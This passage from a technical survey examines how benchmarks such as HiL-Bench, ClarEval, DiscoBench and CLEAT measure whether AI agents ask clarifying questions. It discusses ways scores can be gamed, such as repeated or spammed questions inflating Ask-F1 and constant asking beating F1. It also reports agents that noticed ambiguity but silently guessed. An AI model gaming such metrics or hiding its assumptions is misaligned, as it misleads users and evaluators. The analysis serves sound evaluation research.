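| Metric | GPT-5.4 Nano | 79% / 87% | −8 | 0% / 5% | −5 |
| Metric | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 0 | 5% / 5% | 0 |
| Metric | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 33% | 67 | 70% / 0% | 70 |
| Metric | GPT-5.4 | 100% / 87% | 13 | 0% / 0% | 0 |

Under the permissive prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification on every task, including the clear versions, where nothing was missing. A benchmark with only ambiguous tasks would give it a perfect score.

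A lower rate can also go with better decisions about when to ask. Across both versions of the target tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 75% of the time under the permissive prompt and 47% under the conservative one. Under the conservative prompt, it stopped asking on clear tasks and lost almost no recall. The same change of prompt took GPT-5.4 from asking on almost every metric task, including clear ones, to asking on none, so it missed every gap.

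Suppose an agent estimates how incomplete a task is and asks a question when the estimate passes a threshold. A permissive prompt lowers the threshold and a conservative prompt raises it. If the agent's estimates are distributed the same way for clear and ambiguous tasks, it will ask about the same share of each at any threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved this way on the metric tasks, where its clarification rates for clear and ambiguous tasks fell together from 100% to 5%. Changing the threshold made it ask less often but didn't help it tell the two kinds of task apart.

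Stoisser and colleagues conclude that, in general, prompt wording changes how readily an agent asks without making it reliably sensitive to ambiguity that matters. This is mostly right for the metric tasks, since four of the five agents did little better than chance under either prompt. The target tasks are evidence against it, because Gemini 3 Flash went from a difference of 10 points to one of 94 when only the prompt changed.

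The ask rates fit two explanations of that jump. Gemini 3 Flash may have been able to distinguish the tasks all along, but asked anyway when the prompt invited it to. The conservative prompt would then have only changed its threshold for asking, which made the ability visible. Or the conservative prompt may have led the agent to check whether the description and data already contained the answer, which it would not otherwise have done.

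Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the metric tasks give some support to the idea that prompts can make an agent check for ambiguity. In separate runs where the agents couldn't ask questions, a judge model searched their recorded reasoning for signs that they had noticed the ambiguity, and found none in Gemini 3.1 Pro's metric runs. Yet under the conservative prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 70% of the ambiguous metric tasks and none of the clear ones. Being told to consider asking seems to have made it look for the missing metric, although a model may notice things that its recorded reasoning leaves out.

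The same analysis shows that an agent can notice a gap without mentioning it to the user. On the ambiguous target tasks, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly named the ambiguity in its reasoning in 64% of runs, but none of the final answers in those runs presented the choice as an assumption the user could change. An agent with a clarification rate of zero may therefore have seen no gap, or may have seen one and guessed.

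With 51 tasks, an observed rate of 0% in the table is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The labels are also imperfect. Under the permissive prompt, the judge classified 6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs on the clear target tasks as containing a question about a real gap, so some of the model's false alarms may have been reasonable questions.

If an agent asks for clarification on every task or on none, its recall and false-alarm rate are equal. Testing it under only one prompt then can't show whether a prompt that led it to ask only some of the time would reveal an ability to distinguish tasks that need clarification from those that don't.

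### Requests for help that make no sense

Paired tasks test whether an agent asks at the right time. Another test of judgement is to offer the agent a useless question and see whether it asks that too.

ProactiveBench, described in The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*, gives models images that they can't interpret without a person's help. For example, if an object is behind a block, the model should suggest moving the block. The 22 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, averaged 8.2% accuracy on the part of the benchmark with hidden objects, compared with 98.3% when the objects were in plain view.

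Some models suggested getting help more often than others, which made them seem more proactive. The researchers then replaced the sensible suggestions with nonsensical ones, such as rewinding the video when the task was to interpret a sketch. The seemingly proactive models chose these just as readily. One of them, LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna, chose a sensible suggestion 37% of the time and a nonsensical one 49% of the time. Its apparent proactiveness was probably a tendency to avoid answering and pick any other available option.

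Adding hints to the prompt raised the rate of requests for help, and accuracy rose to 25.8%, which was still no better than chance on average. In 16% of cases, the models kept making suggestions until they ran out of steps.

The researchers also trained two small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers and for requests for help. When the reward for a correct answer was larger, both models became more accurate than all 22 models in the original test, at 37.4% and 38.6%. When the two rewards were equal, a model asked for help constantly and its accuracy fell to 5.4%. A developer who tries to maximise the clarification rate is likely to get the same constant requests and low accuracy.

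*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids rewarding questions for their own sake. From the same point in a conversation, the agent finishes the task several times after asking a particular question and several times with no constraint on its next step. The difference in average score is the question's value to that agent. A small additional model learns to predict this value, and in the finished system, the agent asks only when the prediction is above zero.

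They tested the trained model on IN3, a set of instructions labelled as either underspecified or complete, using two scores. The "vague ask rate" is the share of underspecified instructions on which the agent asks before answering, so an agent that always asks gets 100%. "Judgement accuracy" is the share of all instructions on which the agent correctly decides whether to ask or go ahead. Qwen3-4B, the model they started from, had a judgement accuracy of 66%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on task results did not change this, while imitation of example conversations raised it to 77% and CLEAT raised it to 84%. Qwen3-14B, which is more than three times as large, reached 70% without special training.

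Judgement accuracy depends on the mix of instructions, as the agent that never asks showed, so the 84% is useful mainly for comparison with other results on the same set. Judgement accuracy also doesn't measure whether the agent asked for the right things. The CLEAT agent recovered 68% of the details missing from the underspecified instructions, weighted by importance, compared with 54% for the untrained model.

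### Comparing agents at the same rate

If differences in the rate make agents hard to compare, researchers can give every agent the same number of questions. Zhang and Choi did this with what they call an interaction budget. The system estimates how much clarification would help with each request. With a budget of 10%, it asks a clarifying question and gets an answer for the 10% of requests with the highest estimates, and responds to the rest directly. Zhang and Choi then calculate the gain in accuracy as a share of the gain from clarifying every request.

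Choosing requests at random gives a baseline. Clarifying a random 10% of requests should yield roughly 10% of the possible improvement, and a random 30% roughly 30%. In the example at the start of this section, both agents in effect had a budget of 30%. If every ambiguous request benefits equally from an answer and no clear request benefits, the selective agent gets 90% of the possible improvement and the random agent gets 30%.

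The difficulty lies in producing the scores, since a model's answers can also vary because it doesn't know the facts. Zhang and Choi's method, INTENT-SIM, tries to measure only the uncertainty about what the user meant:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It then plays the user and answers the question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing.
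4. The score is the entropy of the groups, −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*.

In Zhang and Choi's illustration, a user asked how many Grammy awards Whitney Houston has, and the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. 80% of the simulated answers were about awards won and 20% about nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. When the request was to translate a sentence that mentioned a "trunk", 60% of the answers referred to the back of a car and 40% to a large box, which gives 0.97 bits. If the system could ask only one question, it would ask about the trunk because the entropy is higher.

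On factual questions with GPT-3, INTENT-SIM achieved 17%, 29% and 49% of the possible improvement with budgets of 10%, 20% and 30%. The result at the largest budget is clearly better than random, but a simpler method, which measures the spread of the model's direct answers, achieved the same three figures. On translation, INTENT-SIM achieved only 24% of the possible improvement with a budget of 30%, less than random selection would.

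Zhang and Choi also report the probability that a method scores a request that would benefit from clarification higher than one that wouldn't. Guessing gives 0.5. INTENT-SIM had the best result in four of six combinations of task and model, but those results ranged from 0.53 to 0.63, only a little better than guessing.

Asking more questions didn't always help. When Llama 2 7B judged whether one sentence followed from another, INTENT-SIM achieved 24% of the possible improvement with 10% of the inputs clarified, but only 15% with 30% clarified. The clarification rate tripled, but the additional clarifications made the model's answers worse overall.

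These models are several years old. The clarifying questions in the experiment also came from a system that already knew the possible interpretations, so the results only cover when to ask. Huang and colleagues later compared INTENT-SIM with CLEAT, using Qwen3-4B and a threshold chosen on separate data. INTENT-SIM raised judgement accuracy on IN3 from 66% to 73%, so the idea seems to work on a newer model too, though training the agent worked better.

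A fixed budget is easiest to apply to a batch of separate requests that the system can rank before answering any of them. An agent halfway through a long task can't predict whether a more important gap will appear later. Researchers can instead adjust the threshold or the prompt until two such agents ask equally often on a trial set, then compare their results on new tasks.

### Scoring the decision with F1

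Another remedy is to combine precision and recall in a single number. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Matsnev scores whole runs. A run counts as asking if the agent requests clarification at any step, and the score compares this with whether the task was missing something. The tests include household tasks with either an object or its destination removed, and online shopping tasks with details such as colour removed, leaving only the product type and price limit.

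Two agents in the results closely match the example of two agents with the same rate. Each score comes from about 100 tasks, roughly half of them incomplete, so the clarification rate is about 0.5 × recall / precision. On the shopping tasks, the estimated rate is 52% for DeepSeek-v3.2 with a method that keeps a record of the agent's confidence, and 51% for Qwen3.5-35B with Matsnev's method, which rates the request and the next action separately. DeepSeek made the right decision on 16% of the tasks and Qwen on 50%.

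DeepSeek's 16% accuracy is far worse than random. The figures imply that it asked on about 9 of the 50 incomplete tasks and 43 of the 50 complete ones. An agent this consistently wrong must be responding to some difference between the two groups. It may ask when it can't find a matching product, which would happen more often with detailed shopping requests because almost anything satisfies a vague one. If so, it was asking for help with a difficult search, and you couldn't tell that from its clarification rate or its F1 of 0.18.

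An agent that reports a single confidence score and keeps no record of it had an average F1 across the five models of 0.18 on the shopping tasks and 0.39 on the household tasks. Matsnev's method raised these averages to 0.46 and 0.68. These are large improvements, but F1 makes them look better than they are. An agent that always asks has perfect recall and 50% precision when half the tasks are incomplete, which gives it an F1 of 0.67. Fourteen of the 15 combinations of model and method scored below 0.67 on the shopping tasks, and ten did on the household tasks.

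The F1 score of an agent that always asks also rises with the share of incomplete tasks. If *p* is that share, the score is 2*p* / (1 + *p*), which is 0.46 when 30% of tasks are incomplete and 0.89 when 80% are. An F1 of 0.7 would therefore be a good result on the first benchmark, but on the second it would be worse than always asking.

Stoisser and colleagues use the harmonic mean of recall (the share of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asks) and the share of clear tasks on which it correctly stays silent. An agent that always asks scores 0, but one that asks at random half the time scores 0.50. GPT-5.4 scores 0.49 on the target tasks under the conservative prompt, even though it asked about eight times as often on the ambiguous tasks as on the clear ones. The 29-point difference between those two rates shows that it could distinguish ambiguous tasks from clear ones to some extent, but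 the harmonic mean obscures this because low recall reduces the score so much.

No single number avoids all of these problems, so reporting both recall and the false-alarm rate is safest. Readers can then calculate the other scores for the mix of requests they expect and decide how many needless questions they would accept to avoid one wrong guess.

### What a rate can show, including in deployment

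A clarification rate is easy to measure because counting calls to the tool for asking questions requires no labels, simulated user or second set of tasks. For deployed agents, it is often the only figure available, since nobody has marked which user requests were ambiguous.

The clarification rate also limits how well an agent can be doing. If an agent asks on a share *r* of requests and a share *p* are ambiguous, its recall can't exceed *r* / *p*. For example, if 30% of requests are ambiguous, an agent that asks on 5% of requests has asked about at most one in six of the ambiguous ones. An agent that asks on 60% must have asked on at least 30 of every 70 clear requests, a false-alarm rate of 43% or more. An agent that never asks has zero recall, whatever share of requests is ambiguous. GPT-5.4's rate of 0% on the ambiguous metric tasks is therefore enough to show that it failed to ask where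 it should have.

A clarification rate measured in deployment is difficult to interpret. An agent may ask more often after an update because its judgement improved, because its threshold for asking fell, or because users began to trust it with harder work. A higher rate on complex tasks could mean that the agent recognises gaps in the instructions, or only that longer runs give it more opportunities to ask. Users may also write fuller requests once they learn what the agent tends to ask about, which lowers the rate even if the agent hasn't changed.

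Figures on how users respond have similar limits. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but we can't tell from that rate whether the prompts were unnecessary or whether users approved them without reading.

A developer can learn much more from the same logs by having people review a sample of them, as long as the sample includes runs in which the agent didn't ask. Suppose an agent asks on 500 of 10,000 requests, and reviewers judge that 80% of a sample of those questions were needed. That suggests a precision of 80%, or about 400 necessary questions. If reviewers also find that 10% of a sample of the other 9,500 requests had a gap that called for a question, the agent missed about 950. Its recall is then 400 out of 1,350, or roughly 30%, which reviewers couldn't have estimated from the questions alone.

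## Scoring each question against the known gaps

To judge whether an agent asked about the right thing, and not only whether it asked, researchers need to compare each question with a list of what the task is missing. They then calculate precision and recall over individual questions and gaps, rather than over whole requests as in the previous section.

### How HiL-Bench scores questions

HiL-Bench comes with such a list, a register of the 1,131 gaps in its 300 tasks. As Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues explain in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (2026), a revised version of the paper that introduced the benchmark, each entry holds a description of the gap, its exact resolution and several ways in which an agent might phrase the question. A run goes as follows:

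1. The agent receives the incomplete task and starts work, with a tool for asking a human collaborator.
2. When it asks something, a language model compares the question with the task's entries in the register.
3. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the stored resolution. Otherwise it returns the words "irrelevant question".
4. At the end, a program tests the agent's code or checks its database query.

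In the task about "quick pit stops", an agent that asked for the longest time that counts as quick would be told the exact limit. A request to explain the task in more detail would count as irrelevant, because under the rules a question about a general topic is irrelevant unless it identifies a specific gap.

Two numbers describe the questions:

question precision = questions that target a gap / all questions asked

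gap recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 combines them with the F1 formula from the previous section.

Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that faces five gaps, asks 50 questions and resolves four gaps. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, but a harmonic mean stays close to the lower number. They say that this "architecturally prevents gaming through question spam".

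### Repeated and combined questions

However, the formula counts a question as relevant if it targets any gap, even one the agent has already resolved. Suppose the agent in the example asks only about its four gaps, five times each. All 20 questions are relevant, so precision is 100%, recall is 80%, and Ask-F1 is 89%. Asking 50 rewordings of the same four questions would also score 89%. If only the first question about each gap counted, precision for the 20 questions would be 20% and Ask-F1 would be 32%.

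Repetition doesn't seem to have inflated the published scores, however. Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.5 questions per database task, and 54.3% of them, or 2.44, were relevant. It resolved 61.2% of an average of 3.99 gaps, which is also 2.44. The numbers of relevant questions and resolved gaps match to within rounding for all four models in the paper, on both kinds of task. If agents had often asked about gaps they had already resolved, and those questions had counted as relevant, there would be more relevant questions than resolved gaps. So either the agents hardly ever repeated themselves, or the scoring program is stricter than the formula and doesn't count repeated questions as relevant.

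The loophole matters more when developers optimise a model for the score. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward derived from Ask-F1. The reward gives 0.3 points for a question that targets a gap, subtracts 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and adds the final share of gaps found. Elfeki and colleagues report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks.

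HiL-Bench's tool matches each question to at most one gap, the one the question targets most directly. If an agent asks "Which team should get the report, and which version do you mean?", the tool addresses at most one of the two gaps, and the agent has to ask about the other separately. Trinh et al. chose this rule to keep the gaps independent of each other. A real colleague would probably answer both parts, so the rule understates how much an agent that combines questions would learn in practice.

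Precision also depends on the register being complete. A sensible question about a detail that the annotators didn't list gets the same reply as a pointless one. When about half of a model's questions are rejected, as in most of the results below, we can't tell from the score how many of them an experienced engineer would have considered reasonable. People would have to read a sample of them to find out.

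### Every task has gaps

HiL-Bench has no control tasks with no missing information. Its precision score measures restraint to some extent, since an agent loses points for asking about things that aren't missing. But every task has at least three gaps, so asking a few questions is never wrong.

Adding clear tasks would fix this only if they had their own measure, such as the false-alarm rate. On a task with no gaps, recall is zero divided by zero, so Ask-F1 is undefined no matter how many questions the agent asks.

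In *HiL-Dynamics*, a follow-up by the same group, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial harnesses, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With default settings, Codex asked about 0.5 questions per attempt and solved 7% of the tasks at pass@3. The researchers then told Codex that it had to ask questions or it would fail, and that even answers implicit in the code weren't sufficient. With these instructions, it asked 4.7 questions per attempt and solved 53%.

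Instructions alone produced this large gain, on tasks where asking was always right. An instruction to distrust answers implied by the code would probably cause many needless questions on ordinary tasks, a problem HiL-Bench can't detect. The permissive prompts had a similar effect in the paired data-science tests of the previous section.

The experiment also shows that a score measures the whole system, not just the model. The same demand to ask raised Claude Code from 3% to only 12%, and the best instructions the researchers found raised it to 15%. Some harnesses discourage or block questions once the agent has started writing code, so a low score under default settings may reflect the harness's rules as much as the model's judgement. Even with the best instructions, gap recall remained the lower of the two components of Ask-F1 for every system.

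### Results by model and domain

The paper's main results use the same harness for all models. They report pass@3, first with every resolution supplied in advance and then with the tool for asking questions.

| Tasks | Model | Passed, full information | Passed, may ask | Gap recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
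| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
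| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

These are the revised figures, and a few differ by several points from those in the first version. Every Ask-F1 in the table now matches its precision and recall, within rounding. The paper's text still contains some older numbers. For example, it gives a mean Ask-F1 of 37.4% on software tasks, but the four values in the table average about 35%.

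Pass rates are much lower than recall because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass it. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it resolves all four in about 14% of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 36%, close to Claude's 39% on the database tasks.

The two GPT models rarely asked questions, though slightly more than half of those they asked were on target. Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 records of failed runs. Most of the GPT models' reasoning failures on database tasks came from wrong beliefs. These beliefs were about as common when the models could ask questions as when they couldn't, since an agent that hasn't noticed a gap has no reason to ask. On the same tasks, Gemini asked the most questions and had the lowest precision because many of its questions were too broad.

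Claude reportedly notices when it is stuck but doesn't act on it. This may be true, but the evidence is thin. Elfeki and colleagues write that in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", meaning runs in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That is nine of only 20 database runs, and in those runs Claude had no tool for asking questions. With the tool, the figure was eight of 20.

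Trinh and colleagues conclude that each model family has a signature that persists across both kinds of task, but this is not very clear from the questions themselves. On database tasks, Gemini was the imprecise model and Claude was well balanced, while on software tasks Claude had by far the lowest precision and Gemini asked far fewer questions. Only the GPT models behaved similarly on both. They suggest that models tend to guess confidently on software tasks, based on general engineering practice, whereas a database's own vocabulary makes a missing definition easier to notice.

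### Why similar pass rates can go with different scores

On the software tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models and the highest pass rate. These pass rates are based on few tasks, about 14 for Claude and eight for Gemini, so the order could be due to chance. The benchmark's public leaderboard has a clearer example.

The leaderboard combines both domains. As of June 2026, it ranked four models joint first: Claude Opus 4.7 at 27.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 24.3%, GLM-5.1 at 21.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 20.3%, each plus or minus about five points. GPT-5.4 followed at 9.3%. Opus 4.7 was the newest model on the list, so these results may not hold for models released since.

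GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed almost the same share of tasks, but Gemini's Ask-F1 was 43% and GLM's was 30%. Elfeki and colleagues explain that Gemini asks more questions and resolves more gaps, while GLM asks fewer but uses the answers it gets more efficiently to finish tasks.

Their own figures don't fit what they say about the number of questions. GLM's recall was 42% and its precision 23%. With an average of 3.77 gaps per task, it must have asked about seven questions per task to resolve about 1.6 gaps. Gemini's results in the table above work out at 1.8 resolved gaps from fewer than five questions per task, a recall of 48% and a precision of 39%. GLM therefore asked more questions than Gemini, and most of the difference in Ask-F1 comes from GLM's many irrelevant ones.

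This makes the similar pass rates less surprising. An irrelevant question bothers the user but doesn't make the code wrong, so precision has little direct effect on whether a task passes. Recall has a large effect, and the two models differed by only six points in recall.

The pass rate also depends on how the resolved gaps are spread over the tasks, not just on recall. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks with four gaps per task, and both have a recall of 50%. If one agent resolves two gaps in every task, it can't pass any of them. If the other resolves all four gaps in five tasks and none in the rest, it can pass five. Some of GLM's apparent efficiency could come from resolved gaps being concentrated in fewer tasks. Reporting the share of tasks in which an agent resolved every gap would show whether it does.

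### Counting turns in ClarEval

While HiL-Bench counts questions, *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) counts how many turns of conversation the agent needs. It contains three incomplete versions of each of 750 short programming problems: one omits the goal, one omits technical constraints such as a sorting order, and one replaces a precise term with a vague one. A script supplies the user's replies. For example, if the agent asks about the order of a list, the script answers "Sort it descending".

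ClarEval has five measures:

- **Key question coverage** is the share of the user's main intentions, as listed by experts, that the agent's questions cover.
- **Premise identification rate** is the share of missing technical constraints that the agent asks about in its first reply.
- **Missing premises recall** is the share of those constraints that it has clarified by the end of the conversation.
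- **Average turns to clarify** is the average number of the turn in which each clarified constraint was settled. Constraints that the agent never clarified are left out.
- **Efficiency-adjusted recall** gives each clarified constraint a value of 1 / log₂(turn + 1), gives the others zero, and averages over all of them. A constraint settled in turn 1 is worth 1, in turn 2 about 0.63, and in turn 3 it is worth 0.5.

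An average turn count that leaves out the constraints an agent never clarified can make a poor agent look efficient. Aider-GPT5, a coding assistant, averaged 1.58 turns, fewer than Claude Opus 4.1's 1.90, but it clarified 40% of the missing constraints, compared with Claude's 93%. On efficiency-adjusted recall, which corrects for this, Aider scored 0.29 and Claude scored 0.61. The metric also separates two models that both had 64% recall. Qwen3-Coder took 1.65 turns and scored 0.46, while Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.40 turns and scored 0.37.

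Li and colleagues calculated these adjusted scores from each agent's average number of turns, which can distort the scores. If an agent settles half of the constraints in turn 1 and the other half in turn 3, its score under the definition is 0.75, but calculating it from the average, 2 turns, gives 0.63.

ClarEval and HiL-Bench treat combined questions in opposite ways. Suppose a task has three gaps, and an agent either puts all three questions into one message or asks one question per turn:

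| | All three in one message | One question per turn |
|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench: gap recall | 33% | 100% |
| HiL-Bench: Ask-F1 | 50% | 100% |
| ClarEval: missing premises recall | 100% | 100% |
| ClarEval: average turns to clarify | 1 | 2 |
| ClarEval: efficiency-adjusted recall | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Li and colleagues found that GPT5-Coder, which had the best efficiency-adjusted recall at 0.72, tended to combine its questions, while Qwen2.5-Coder often identified a second gap only after the user had answered a question about the first. A user interrupted during other work usually finds one message with three questions less trouble than three messages, so ClarEval better reflects what that user would want.

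But none of ClarEval's measures penalizes irrelevant questions. An agent that sends 30 questions in its first message, three of them useful, gets a perfect score on the task in the table. The formula for key question coverage counts only the intentions covered, although Li and colleagues say the measure discourages excessive questions.

One of their results is also hard to interpret. The eleven agents covered 77% to 87% of the key intentions in a single reply but only 38% to 75% over a whole conversation, and every agent's coverage fell. The researchers infer that asking well at the start and asking well over a conversation are separate skills. That may be true, but later questions can only add to what the first reply covered, so the two settings must differ in something besides the number of turns. Perhaps the agents wrote their first reply differently, or the scoring program gave credit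 differently.

### Marking clear steps as well as ambiguous ones

DiscoBench, a test for agents that answer hard questions by searching the web, includes the clear cases that HiL-Bench lacks. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote its 211 multi-step tasks, mostly in Chinese, for *When Search Agents Should Ask*. They marked each step as clear or ambiguous. Each task has one to three ambiguous steps, for a total of 463. At an ambiguous step, the agent might find several entities that fit the description, several versions of a fact, more than one way to rank things, or a mistake in the user's request.

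Detection F1 scores the agent's decision at each step it reaches. At an ambiguous step, asking about the ambiguity counts as a hit, while not asking or asking about something else counts as a miss. Asking at a clear step counts as a false alarm. The score combines precision and recall over these decisions, so unlike Ask-F1, it falls when an agent interrupts the user at a clear step.

Two further measures assess the quality of the questions agents asked: the share that correctly targeted the ambiguity, and the share after which the agent got past the step. These need to be separate from detection because an agent can score poorly on detection and still ask well-targeted questions. When given no hint that requests might be ambiguous, Qwen3.6-Max had the lowest detection F1 of eleven models, at 16%, but the highest share of questions on target, at 94.7%. MiniMax-M2.7 asked almost nine times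 as often, and 78.6% of its questions were on target.

However, Qwen's 94.7% is based on only about 15 questions in the whole benchmark, or 0.07 per task, and an agent that asks so rarely may be picking only the most obvious gaps. In a second run, where the prompt warned of possible ambiguity, Qwen asked six times as often and 90.8% of its questions were still on target, which suggests that it does ask good questions when it asks.

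The warning raised mean detection F1 from 45.3% to 64.9% across the ten models with valid results in both runs, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7's detection F1 rose from 48.9% to 68.9%, yet it got slightly fewer answers right. An agent can handle one ambiguous step well and still fail on another, or on the search itself.

Detection F1 has the weakness described in the previous section, that an agent can score well by asking constantly. The published accuracy and F1 figures imply that roughly half of the steps the agents reached were ambiguous. An agent that asked at every step, and always about the right thing, would then score about 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without the warning, scored 64.5%.

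Tao and colleagues also sorted the agents' behaviour at 146 ambiguous steps. Agents that searched and then asked got past the step 93.4% of the time on average, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed at once and 51.9% for those that kept searching and then guessed. Agents chose when to ask, so part of this difference may reflect differences between the steps where they asked and those where they guessed. Even so, agents often guessed correctly. An agent that misses a gap in DiscoBench therefore often still succeeds, which makes a good final answer weaker evidence that it noticed the gap.

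### Comparing a question with a reference question

Many datasets don't list the gaps in each ambiguous request and give only one example of a good clarifying question. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) trains a small model to decide whether to ask and what to ask about, then tests it with two scores that use such examples as references.

Their "clarification dimension accuracy" compares the kind of information requested, such as a budget or a location. A language model judges whether the agent's question is about the same dimension as the reference, and the score is the share of questions that match. Their other score measures similarity of meaning. A program turns both questions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

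similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two embeddings, and texts with similar meanings should get a value close to 1.

Both scores can penalise good questions. In the quarterly report example, suppose the reference question is "Which team should receive the report?" An agent that asks "Finance or product?" is asking for the same information, but its question shares few words with the reference, so its similarity may be low. An agent that asks "Do you want the version with the salaries?" has found the other real gap, possibly the more dangerous one, but both scores penalise it. A useless question such as "Which team wrote the report?" could easily score high on similarity because it shares most of its words with the reference.

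On CLAMBER, the collection of ambiguous queries described earlier, similarity scores seem to distinguish poorly between models. Llama-3.1-8B asked about the reference dimension in 33.0% of cases and the trained CLAIM model did so in 63.7%, but their similarity scores were 63.8 and 65.5 out of 100. Two questions about the same request probably have a lot in common whatever they ask for, so a better question scores only slightly higher.

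Matching on the dimension is the better of the two scores because it ignores wording, but it still allows only one right answer per request. CLEAT's evaluation on IN3, another of the three test sets, gave credit for every missing detail, so an agent could start with any of them. HiL-Bench's register also accepts a question about any gap, in many different wordings.

Yang and colleagues also asked experts and ordinary users to compare CLAIM's responses with those of other models, on 100 sampled requests per comparison. CLAIM won more often than it lost against most of the models. Ties were more common against larger models, such as Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, because people often found both responses about equally useful. If two different questions can be equally useful, scoring them against a single reference question will count at least one of them as wrong.

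## How much the answer told the agent, and whether it mattered

Ask-F1 gives equal credit to every question that targets a real gap, regardless of how much the agent learns from the answer. In the quarterly report example, "Which team?" always rules out two of the four combinations of file and recipient. If the agent asks "Do you want the short version sent to the product team?", a "yes" settles both the file and the recipient, but a "no" leaves three combinations. Information theory provides a way to measure this difference.

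### Entropy and expected information gain

Zhang and Choi applied entropy to simulated answers, but it can also measure how uncertain an agent is about what the user wants. Here, *pᵢ* in the formula H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ* is the probability the agent assigns to interpretation *i* of the request. Two equally likely interpretations give 1 bit of entropy, four give 2 bits, and each further doubling adds 1 bit.

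The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy afterwards, with each possible answer weighted by its probability:

expected gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose the agent considers all four combinations of version and team equally likely, so its entropy is 2 bits. Either answer to "Which team?" leaves two combinations, or 1 bit of entropy, so the agent gains 1 bit. The question about the short version and the product team gets a "yes" a quarter of the time, which leaves no uncertainty. A "no" leaves three combinations, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58, or 1.19 bits, so the agent gains only 0.81 bits from this question.

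Both figures assume that the user's answer is always right, but people misread questions and reply carelessly. If a yes-or-no answer is right only 80% of the time, a question that splits the four combinations into two pairs leaves the agent 80% sure which pair contains the correct one. The agent still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the pair, so the gain falls from 1 bit to 0.28, a loss of almost three quarters.

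### Judging a single answer

A question's expected gain is calculated before anyone answers it, and its realised gain is calculated from the answer the agent receives. The question that isolates a single combination has an expected gain of 0.81 bits, but a "yes" provides 2 bits and a "no" provides 0.42. An agent's realised gain over a handful of conversations therefore depends partly on luck.

The obvious measure of realised gain, entropy before the answer minus entropy after it, can be badly wrong. Suppose a report could go to one of three teams, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.90 to finance, 0.05 to product and 0.05 to legal. The user says that finance is wrong. The agent now considers product and legal equally likely, so its entropy has risen from 0.57 bits to 1 bit. The measured gain is negative, even though the answer stopped the report from going to the wrong people.

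The Kullback–Leibler divergence handles this case better because it measures how far the agent's beliefs moved:

divergence = Σ new *pᵢ* × log₂(new *pᵢ* / old *pᵢ*)

The probabilities of product and legal each rose tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, so the divergence is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If the user had confirmed finance, the divergence would have been only 0.15 bits. Entropy reduction and divergence differ for single answers, but averaged over the possible answers to "Is it finance?", both are 0.47 bits.

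Divergence also has a weakness, because it counts movement away from the reading the user intended as well as movement toward it. When researchers know which reading the user intended, they can instead compare the probability the agent gave that reading before and after the answer, using log₂(after / before). The table compares the three measures, in bits.

| What happens | Entropy reduction | Divergence | Movement towards the truth |
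|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is 90% sure of finance, and the user confirms it | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| The agent is 90% sure of finance, and the user, who wants product, rules finance out | −0.43 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| The agent is undecided between two teams, the user wants product, and the agent misreads the reply and becomes 90% sure of finance | 0.53 | 0.53 | −2.32 |

Only the last measure detects the misreading, but it requires a known intent, so it works in tests and training and not in deployment.

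### Estimating the gain with a language model

Real requests don't come with a list of readings and their probabilities, so researchers have to get both from a language model. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, developed a method for doing so and tested it on the game of 20 Questions, in which the player has to identify a person, animal or object. At each turn:

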